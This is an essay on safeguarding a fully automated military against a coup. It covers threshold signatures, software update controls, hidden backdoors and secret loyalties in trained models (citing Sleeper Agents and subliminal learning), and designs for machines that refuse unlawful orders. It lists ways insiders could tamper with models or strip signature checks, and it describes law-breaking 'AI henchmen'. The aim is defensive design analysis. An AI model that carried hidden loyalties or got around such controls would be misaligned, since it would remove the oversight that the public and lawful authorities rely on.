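Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 10, and a key of 1 would mean a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, so holder 1 knows no more about the key than a stranger does. Real keys work the same way with numbers of about 76 digits. For a three-of-five rule, the software uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The group can then lose any two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about the key.

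### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, company executives insert cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. An army needs something stricter, because anyone who copied the key while it was rebuilt could command the machines alone from then on. With a threshold signature, the holders of the key shares sign together, and the full key never exists in one place.

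The best-known scheme is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. In the first round, each holder's device picks secret random numbers and publishes commitments, which are values that lock in the numbers without revealing them. In the second round, a coordinator sends each device the order and the list of commitments. The device hashes these with the public key to get a number called the challenge, which it uses to compute its part of the signature. The coordinator then adds the parts together to form the complete signature.

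The toy key shows why this works. The key equals twice the first share minus the second, modulo 11: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which reduces to 7. Suppose the challenge is 4 and the two holders' random numbers are 5 and 9.

- Holder 1 sends 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which becomes 8.
- Holder 2 sends 9 − 4 × 2 = 1.
- The coordinator adds them and gets 9.

Someone with the whole key, 7, would add the random numbers to get 5 + 9 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and then calculate 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11. The holders produced the same signature without anyone calculating the whole key. The real protocol gives each holder two random numbers per signature, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.

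An attacker who controls fewer than k holders can't forge a signature, even if he also runs the coordinator, but he can block one. Any holder the coordinator has picked can also block a signature by refusing to answer or sending an invalid response. If two of the five holders refuse, only one of the ten possible trios can sign, so the coordinator should replace whoever refuses instead of repeatedly picking trios at random.

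FROST has two weaknesses that matter more for an army than for a company, and the first is how the key is created. The specification describes a trusted dealer who generates the key, hands out the shares and must then delete everything. A contractor who did this job and kept a copy of the key could sign any order alone, and the signature would look normal. It is safer for each holder to choose a secret number and give shares of it to the whole group. Each holder then adds up the shares received, and the sum is that holder's share of the key. The key is the total of the secret numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

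The other weakness is that the signature looks the same whichever three people made it. Unless the command record separately logs who took part, a court investigating an unlawful order can't tell which three of the five approved it.

A simpler design has each machine check ordinary signatures from three of the five keyholders. This shows who approved the order and needs no new cryptography. But every machine must store all five public keys, and someone has to update 10,000 machines each time a keyholder changes. With a threshold signature, the machines store one public key, which can stay the same when keyholders change.

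### NIST's work and the warning of December 2026

NIST, the US government's standards institute, is still collecting threshold schemes and has not yet recommended any. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites teams to submit specifications, open-source code and performance tests. A threshold version of a NIST signature must produce signatures that existing software can check. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 previews in three rounds, including one of FROST. Full submissions were originally due on 19 October, but in late November NIST had still not confirmed a date. It expected to publish a first report around 2027.

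FROST's security depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, and NIST plans to stop allowing signatures of this kind by 2035. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

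The NSA didn't name the affected systems. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that officials said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

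Four of the five published versions of FROST use curves of about that size. If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to calculate the group's private key from its public key, which every captured drone contains. The attacker could then sign orders without corrupting any of the holders.

For now, the cautious choice is probably three separate signatures using ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, which Valsorda considers sound. At the largest size, the three together take up about 14 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical FROST signature, and the difference would matter on a jammed radio link. Three of the previews at NIST are threshold versions of ML-DSA. Designers should be able to replace whichever scheme they choose. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another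 quantum-resistant signature scheme, and a team still presented a threshold version of HAWK to NIST that autumn. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms as the real test of readiness.

### Choosing k and n

A higher k makes the group harder to capture but also harder to assemble. If each holder is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least k of n is

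P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The same formula gives the chance that a plotter can corrupt enough holders, with p as the chance of corrupting each one. The table assumes that each holder is reachable with probability 0.9 and corruptible with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Enough holders are reachable | A plotter can corrupt enough |
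|---|---|---|
| One key | 90% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five people to approve an order is more secure than relying on a single key, and less likely to leave the group unable to approve one. Requiring all five is very secure, but the group couldn't approve anything four times in ten.

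These figures hold only if the holders are independent. A president who appoints all five can choose people who will sign whatever he sends them, and the rule then protects no better than one key. If he appoints two loyal holders, he needs only one of the other three to sign. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 5% when he starts with one loyal holder and 0.9% when he starts with none. Designers should therefore count how many holders each politician can appoint or dismiss before they choose k.

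Reachability has the same problem. One missile could kill all five holders if they work in the same building.

### Who holds the shares

If any three members of a five-person group that includes the president can approve an order, three of the others could start a war without him. A better design requires both the president's signature and the group's. In a self-coup, the president has already signed, so the group only needs to be able to stop him by withholding its signature.

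One plausible group has these five members:

- the defence minister
- the chief of the defence staff, who knows whether the plan makes military sense
- a legislative leader from another party
- a retired judge whom the highest court selects, since a sitting judge might later have to rule on the order
- the head of the national audit office, who serves a long fixed term

In many countries the president or prime minister can replace the first two holders at will, so a three-of-five rule would leave the 27% risk. Requiring four approvals for the most dangerous orders cuts the risk to 2.8%, because that leader then needs two of the three independent holders to approve.

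Shamir also showed how to give important people more shares. In a company that requires three shares per signature, a president who holds three can sign alone. An inspector should therefore check how many shares each person holds.

### Which acts need the group

The group should approve decisions that change what the force is for or where it can go. It shouldn't approve individual shots.

| Act | Approval needed |
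|---|---|
| Take machines out of storage and arm them | President and three of five |
| Send the force to a new theatre | President and three of five |
| Use it inside the country | President and four of five, including the legislative leader |
| Change the machines' rules or keys | Four of five, to carry out a statute |
| Shoot down incoming missiles, or return fire | None beyond standing orders |
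| Stop an operation | None beyond the authority to order a stop |

Arming stored machines should require approval from several people because it is the last point at which their refusal leaves a plotter with no force. Once the machines are armed and near the capital, the approvers have to rely on the machines themselves to reject the next order.

### Successors and dead holders

When a minister leaves office, the successor needs a share and the old share has to stop working. Shamir's method allows this without changing the key. The holders draw a new line through the same secret, such as 7 + 5x, which gives new shares of 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new one, 6, gets 3 instead of the secret, 7.

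Regular refreshing also protects against an attacker who steals shares slowly. Someone who steals one share a year from a three-of-five group has the key after three years, unless the group refreshes its shares between thefts. Brandão and Peralta require teams to discuss how their schemes would recover from this kind of attack.

But even after a refresh, three former holders who all kept their old shares could still sign together. After an election that replaces most of the group, the holders should generate a new key and have the machines stop accepting the old one. Issuing the new shares also requires enough current holders to cooperate, so they can obstruct a successor whose appointment they dispute.

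Empty seats can do as much harm as disputed ones. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. A president who wanted to discredit the approval rule could leave seats empty until the army complained that it couldn't get orders signed.

If an attack kills three of the five holders and destroys their shares, the key is permanently lost. Giving each holder a deputy with a copy of the share raises the chance of reaching three seats to 99.999%, under the same assumptions as before. It also gives a plotter two people to target for each seat, which raises the chance of capturing three seats from 0.9% to 5.1%.

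If the number of approvals required fell automatically when key holders died, a plotter would have a reason to kill them. A reserve group, perhaps of regional governors, could instead hold a separate key that can only install new holders. Installing them would take two days, during which any surviving holder could object. Standing orders for defence would remain in force in the meantime.

### Speed, and approval in advance

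Waiting for several people to approve an order gives an enemy more time to act. Requiring approval from three of five key holders takes less time than it may seem, because the order doesn't have to wait for the slowest two. If each holder takes 30 minutes to reply on average, with independent and exponentially distributed waiting times, the third reply arrives after about 24 minutes on average, compared with 69 minutes for all five. But 24 minutes is still far too long once drones are in the air.

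The group can avoid most of this delay by approving a limited mission in advance. If tension is rising over a strait, for example, the group might approve the use of 200 machines for 14 days, within 50 kilometres of the coast, with permission to attack vessels that fire first. The commander then cites this approval as the legal basis of each order he signs, so he can act immediately at any hour.

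If nobody foresaw an attack, standing orders would cover defence, but a strike on the enemy's bases would have to wait for the group's approval. The group could approve such a strike in advance on condition that enemy missiles land first, but a plotter or a third country could then try to fake that condition. A half-hour wait before striking back seems acceptable for most states, but perhaps not for a small country that could lose its airfields in that time.

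Advance approval is also the easiest way to undermine the requirement that several people approve an order. If the approved zones get wider with each renewal, or a mission continues after the crisis that justified it has ended, the group has started to issue blanket permission.

### How the rule fails

A plotter who threatens the holders has to reach several of them at nearly the same time, so they should live and work in different places. They should also vote without seeing one another's answers, so that a plotter can't win each of them over by pointing to how the others voted.

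Holders may also approve things they don't understand. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wallet needed several people's signatures. The hackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check the content of every message before signing. For an army, that means giving holders devices from different suppliers, each of which displays the whole order. Auditors could also occasionally send fake orders with an obvious fault and record who tries to approve them, much as airports insert images of fake bombs into baggage scans.

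Emergency bypasses are harder to rule out, because some are sensible. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the master key for the domain name system in safes that staff can't use without several outside volunteers. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling, so some posted their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and watched the signing by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Everyone behaved well, but for that day ICANN's employees held the keys that were meant to restrain them. If an army's bypass needs only the president's signature, the president can avoid the need for other approvals by declaring an emergency. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it expects some leaders would never try without a clear opportunity.

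Finally, a signature check protects nothing if someone can install software that skips it. A partial remedy is to keep the machines' maps and targeting software encrypted and have the key holders jointly decrypt them for each mission. A machine that skipped the check would then still lack the files it needs to fight. But the protection ends once the first machine has the decrypted files, because anyone who controls that machine's software can copy them to the rest.

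## Controlling who can change the software

An order to a fully automated force might need the president's signature and three others, but the machines check for those signatures only because they are programmed to. Someone who can change the software can delete the check, replace the stored public keys with his own, or retrain the machines to treat his orders as lawful. Authority over updates is therefore a form of command authority, and arguably the highest form, because an order eventually expires while an update changes how the machines respond to every later order. A general plotting a coup has to win over human officers one at a time, whereas a software update could change how 10,000 machines behave overnight.

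### One update, from pictures to drones

Suppose an army's patrol drones keep mistaking tractors for rocket launchers. The supplier collects new pictures and retrains the model, and two months later 10,000 drones install the new version. People at every step could also have made other changes to how the drones behave.

| Step | Who has access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and label pictures | Data contractors | Label a type of police van as an enemy vehicle |
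| Retrain the model | The supplier's engineers and their AI tools | Teach the model to favour one person's orders |
| Write the code around the model | Programmers and their AI tools | Remove the signature check |
| Test the new version | Supplier and ministry | Leave out the tests it would fail |
| Build the release | Whoever runs the build server | Swap a file after the reviewers have finished |
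| Sign the release | Key holders | Approve a version that nobody examined |
| Distribute it | Whoever runs the update server | Send a different version to the 50 drones nearest the capital |
| Install it | Depot technicians | Change the settings, or load a false list of offices and keys |

Anduril's Altius drones can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on a setting, so a technician could switch them from one to the other without changing the code.

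### Safeguards along the way

Software companies have suffered most of these attacks already. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it, and by then could write the code and publish releases. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because his logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

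The obvious remedy is to have different people write, test and release each version. The Pentagon has adopted part of this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires a human to approve AI-written changes to anything critical for safety or security. Development teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. As Harper reports it, the approval rule would seem to let a developer's immediate colleague approve a change. If a change affects whose orders the machines obey, the reviewer should work for a different institution from the developer.

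Separate jobs don't help much if one stolen key can release anything. The Update Framework, which Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues described in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), divides the signing into four roles:

- The root role lists which keys may perform each of the other roles.
- The targets role signs the hash and length of every approved file.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the files that belong together, so an attacker can't combine new targeting software with an old list of protected sites.
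- The timestamp role signs a short, soon-expiring statement of which snapshot is the latest. If the statements stop arriving, the machine can tell that someone may be withholding updates.

Any role can require several signatures. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be on a server that is always running, but it can't authorize new software. A thief who steals only that key can keep the machines on their current version for a while. The root and targets keys stay offline. In an automated force, the group that approves changes to the machines' rules could hold the root role under its threshold signature. The targets role could require signatures from the supplier, the ministry's test centre and the audit office.

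Even three honest signatures would not have stopped the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers got into its build system and replaced a source file each time the software was compiled. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Reproducible builds defend against this. Programmers remove everything that varies between compilations, such as dates, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. If the audit office compiles the source itself and gets a different hash from the supplier's, it knows that something has been altered.

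The hash of each approved version should then go into a log like the one for orders. The ministry could publish the hash, since it reveals nothing useful about the model, and leave a sealed copy of the model in escrow with a court, to be opened in a dispute. The log should also record how many machines received each version and where, or nobody would notice a special release for 50 drones near the capital.

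Releasing software in stages limits the damage from mistakes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If 100 drones run a new version for a week before the rest get it, a fault that appears in one drone in 200 each day has a 97% chance (1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰) of appearing at least once. The army also needs to be able to restore the old version. Machines that follow The Update Framework reject any version number lower than their own, because attackers often try to reinstall old software with known security flaws, so the army has to reissue the old software under a new, higher number. Staging does not protect against a model that behaves well until a particular day after the full release.

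These rules can be ignored unless the machines enforce them. Each time a machine starts, a small program in memory that no update can alter should check the software's signatures, version number and proof of logging, and refuse to run software that fails any of these checks. Phones and game consoles have worked roughly like this for years. Someone who can open a machine and replace its board can get around the checks, but a plotter would need access to the depots and enough time to do this to thousands of drones.

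The main objection to strict controls on software changes is that they are slow. If an enemy changes its radio frequencies, the drones may need new software within two days. The army could use a quicker procedure for files that only describe the enemy's equipment, and keep the slow one for rules, keys and retrained models. But a plotter could then get around the slow procedure by presenting his change as a description of equipment, for example by adding police vans to the list of enemy vehicles.

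### Why retraining is harder to check than code

A reviewer can read the lines that changed between two versions of ordinary code, but retraining a model changes billions of numbers slightly, and nobody can tell what those changes mean by reading them.

Retraining a model to check it costs as much as the original training, but auditors could rerun a sample of the training instead. If the supplier saves the model at 100 points during training and the auditors repeat 10 of the 100 segments, chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of checking the one segment that somebody tampered with. Even then they could miss a small change, because repeated runs on today's chips often differ slightly. If the tampering was in the training data, rerunning the training on the same data would reproduce its effects, so the comparison would not reveal it.

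Random testing can miss rare faults. A model that misbehaves in one situation out of a million will pass 100,000 random tests without a failure about 90% of the time. If 10,000 drones run that model and each meets 100 situations a day, one of them will misbehave about once a day. Someone who plants a fault deliberately can choose a trigger that random tests will almost never contain. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing its outputs would find.

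Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment does not show that such behaviour is likely to arise by accident.

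A secret loyalty is the worst case of a hidden behaviour. If each model passes it on to the next, as Forethought fears, it could be introduced years before any army buys the software. Audits for hidden objectives may catch some cases, but release procedures have to be designed on the assumption that audits will miss others. This is a good reason to keep the part of the machine that checks orders as ordinary code, small enough to read and separate from anything trained. A model with a secret loyalty could still misreport what it detects, but it couldn't change the list of people whose orders the machine accepts.

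### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 American courts took up the question of who controls the next version of a military model. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

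On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, or he would declare the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, though he also required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" on a new contract.

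The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much control Anthropic had, and the government did not dispute most of this account. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The usage restrictions were purely contractual. Each update was a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and the government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

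On 27 August the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found no reason to think the company would sabotage its product, and noted that many other suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

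The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, passed in 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review exclusions under that law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. Anthropic had said that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Gregory Katsas, one of the judges in the majority, had said at the hearing in May that "AI three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but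 held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

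The judges disagreed about the law and about whether anyone had reason to distrust this company. The majority in Washington was right on the technical point, and its reasoning applies to every supplier. A company that cannot access the model the army uses now still has a great deal of power if it trains the model the army will need in three months.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

During the lawsuits, the White House turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. In a June 2026 memorandum, it directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, shut down or weaken an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly change it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

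As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum requires them to report these exceptions to two White House advisers but doesn't require them to tell Congress.

The clause is a sensible protection against a company's secret loyalty, but it doesn't specify who in the government must approve a change. An update that made every machine put the president's orders above the law would satisfy the clause if a single official knew and agreed.

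Opponents of a supplier's veto have a good democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The danger is real. Wisely or not, Elon Musk limited where Ukraine's military could fight in September 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

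The argument for a veto is that automation removes most of the other people who could refuse. A supplier's engineers may be among the last people whose cooperation a president needs, and they learn what he wants before the machines are built. A requirement that use be "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when the executive branch interprets the law for itself. Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards a leader can't remove alone.

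Anthropic's veto was much weaker than that, because the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The refusal did let the public and Congress learn what the Pentagon had asked for. Such disclosure may get harder, because a presidential order of 20 November tells federal contractors to inform the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications the White House considers privileged. Crowell & Moring describes the order in a notice that appears beside its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

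A company should be free to decline a contract and say why in public, but it should have no means of changing or stopping the machines after it delivers them, because a chief executive with that power could use it to stage a coup. The government should not be able to retrain the machines without signatures from outside the executive branch. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits. If Congress did, and the people who sign software releases enforced those limits, less would depend on the conscience of one company.

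### What F-35 buyers depend on

Allies that fly the American F-35 fighter already depend on the United States in the way the Pentagon feared depending on Anthropic. In 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the aircraft's source code, including Britain, which had pressed for it for years. The aircraft also rely on mission data files to help them recognise enemy radars and missiles, and laboratories at an air base in Florida prepare these files for most allies.

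In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European politicians asked whether the F-35 had a kill switch. The programme office said it didn't. That was probably true, but the aircraft still depend on new data files and spare parts. Without them, they would still fly, but they would get worse at surviving against an enemy that kept changing its defences. An automated force would lose its value faster because it relies on software to fight as well as to fly.

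Israel negotiated better terms and runs some of its own electronics and software on its F-35s. A state buying automated forces from an ally could ask for more: a copy of the model and its source code in escrow, the ability to build and retrain versions itself, and machines that install only software it has signed. The signature requirement would stop the ally from changing whom the machines obey, but the ally could still withhold updates, and few buyers could train an equally good replacement.

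### One supplier or several

The White House wants models from several vendors so that the government isn't stuck with one. Forethought recommends several suppliers to stop one secret loyalty from spreading through the whole military. These aims need different arrangements, because a ministry that can switch suppliers but runs one model on every machine is protected against a supplier's price rise or refusal but still vulnerable to a hidden loyalty.

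Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering a secretly disloyal model, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the whole force is disloyal. With five suppliers that each equip a fifth of the force, the chance that at least one supplier's machines are disloyal rises to 9.6%, while the chance that three or more suppliers' machines are disloyal falls to about 0.008%. Using five suppliers is better only if the loyal machines would resist the disloyal ones.

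The army could instead put two suppliers' models in each machine and allow an attack only if both agree. The chance that both suppliers are disloyal is 0.02², or 0.04%. But either supplier could now disarm the machine, and the chance that at least one is disloyal roughly doubles, to 4%. This arrangement suits attacks that can wait but works poorly for missile defence.

Both calculations assume that the suppliers are independent, which is doubtful. Suppliers may use the same chips, cloud companies and open-source code, or use a rival's model to write their software and training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model could pass a preference to another through data that seemed unrelated to that preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. A ministry should therefore ask where each model came from before counting its supplier as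 a separate one.

More suppliers also mean more engineers with access, more build servers to guard and more releases to test. A small country may not have enough good inspectors for five suppliers, in which case two that it can examine properly are probably safer. However many there are, each supplier needs its own build system and signing keys, because a plotter who controls a shared update server that can sign releases could alter every supplier's software.

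## Building refusal of unlawful orders into the machines

Control over software releases stops a plotter from removing overnight a rule against obeying unlawful orders, but designers have to write that rule first. Suppose a president and enough key holders sign an order to arrest the opposition. If the signatures are valid, the log is complete and the software is the approved version, the machines will make the arrests unless their designers have given them a way to refuse.

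### Loyal within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed proposal, for AI agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. Such an agent would serve its principal, the person who instructs it, but refuse to break the law for them.

The alternative is what *Law-Following AI* calls an AI henchman, which is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. It breaks the law whenever the gain to its principal outweighs that risk. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because police might find the drugs if they stopped him.

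A henchman is most dangerous when serving someone who risks little by breaking the law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and in dissent Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the case of a president who orders the navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that human commandos would still have a legal duty to refuse. AI henchmen might carry out the order, because no court can meaningfully punish them.

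The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent can't break it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Today's models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would instead train agents to follow the law in general.

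The machines wouldn't have to follow every law. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure exactly which laws to include, but they give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone. An army would have to add the law of armed conflict.

They would also let an agent take some actions that may be illegal, since the law is often unclear, but they leave open how much legal risk it may run. One way to set the limit is to compare the harm H from obeying an unlawful order with the harm R from refusing a lawful one. If p is the probability that the order is unlawful, the machine should refuse when

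p × H > (1 − p) × R, which means p > R / (R + H)

If wrongly detaining legislators is 50 times as bad as wrongly leaving them free, the machine should refuse an order to detain them once the probability that the order is unlawful exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. For an order to shoot down an incoming missile, wrongly refusing might be 50 times as bad as wrongly obeying, in which case the machine should obey unless it is about 98% sure that the order is unlawful. These ratios largely determine how obedient the army is, so the legislature should set them.

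The proposal starts with government because the usual remedies are weakest there. Victims can sue a company that uses an AI henchman, and prosecutors can charge its managers, but immunity often protects the state and its officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they follow the law, and that agencies prove this in a specified test before deployment. They focus mainly on domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and prison. They also raise, but don't fully resolve, the constitutional question of whether such a condition would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

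### A drone that objects, and orders written as code

Probasco and Jang instead started with a battlefield thought experiment, the Thompson drone, named after the pilot who intervened at My Lai. They don't recommend building one. In May 2025 they thought it was impossible at the time but increasingly plausible, since infantry already trained with drones and companies advertised software that could distinguish unarmed civilians from fighters. A drone that only objected might not be enough, because a commander could ignore it or shoot it down.

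A fully automated force has no soldiers to persuade, so a Thompson drone would be one machine checking another. It would be useful only if it didn't share the other machine's software and mistakes.

Under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registration scheme that Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, a defence ministry would record an Accountable Officer for each autonomous system, who answers for what the system does. A planner would write the mission order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules in code. Each rule states a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and whom the machine must notify. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock checks the rules, then allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named officer. For some kinds of attack, the order could require approval from several officers, each through a separately run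 interlock.

The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A chip in the drone holds four of the rules and applies them to every manoeuvre, even after the radio link drops. If the drone stays out of contact, its authority ends at the limits in the mission plan. When officers delegate authority to other machines, they can only narrow it. An unauthorised change to the model in the field can trigger revocation.

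AULA is good at stopping a machine or a junior officer from going beyond their orders. It is much less help when the order itself is unlawful, because the military writes the rules of engagement and the mission plan that the interlock enforces. The architecture allows clauses that apply current legislation and court decisions, but someone has to choose to include them. Blycha and colleagues also leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

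### One order through four designs

At 2 a.m. on the day of a vote to remove him from office, a president orders 60 machines to detain 30 people as suspected agents of a hostile state. The order doesn't mention that all 30 are legislators, and it comes with a justice ministry opinion that emergency powers permit the arrests.

Machines with a fixed prohibition would hold a list of legislators, signed by the legislature's clerk, and immediately reject any order to detain someone on it unless the legislature had signed its consent. An inspector could read the code, and a legal opinion could not override it. Germany's constitution has a similar rule for human police, who need the Bundestag's permission to arrest a member unless they catch the member during the crime or the following day. The US Constitution also protects members of Congress from arrest, but the Supreme Court has read its exceptions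 to cover all crimes, so Congress would have to pass a new statute to establish the prohibition. A president could still get around it without ordering the machines to detain anyone, for example by having them close the roads around members' homes, citing a gas leak, and sending police to the doors.

A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might connect the addresses with the vote and work out what the roadblocks are for. It can also handle cases that nobody listed. But the president could split the operation so that each machine gets one harmless-looking job, such as driving a van to a particular street. Testing the model is the only way inspectors can check that it would refuse unlawful orders.

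A separate legal reviewer, a second model from another supplier, would see all the jobs together and judge operations without carrying them out. Davidson suggested something close to this to Filan, with one company's system controlling a robot and another company's system able to shut it down. The reviewer might still accept the ministry's opinion, and a plotter who knows about the reviewer will try to retrain it or feed it a false account.

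The machines could also hold the order and refer it to a judge. Waiting would do little harm here, because police can watch the 30 houses until morning. The judge can ask who suspects these people and on what evidence, and can telephone the legislature. A government lawyer is a weaker check. Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US army and air force in February 2025, and a president could dismiss any lawyer who objected. Judges can't review thousands of orders a day, and a plotter could cut the line to the court, so the machines must not carry out an arrest order if no judge answers.

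The designs work better together. Fixed prohibitions could cover a few acts, and a reviewer could examine every operation inside the country and send the doubtful ones to a judge. Missile defence should bypass both the reviewer and the judge, since even a plotter could do little harm by shooting down missiles.

### What models do when researchers test them

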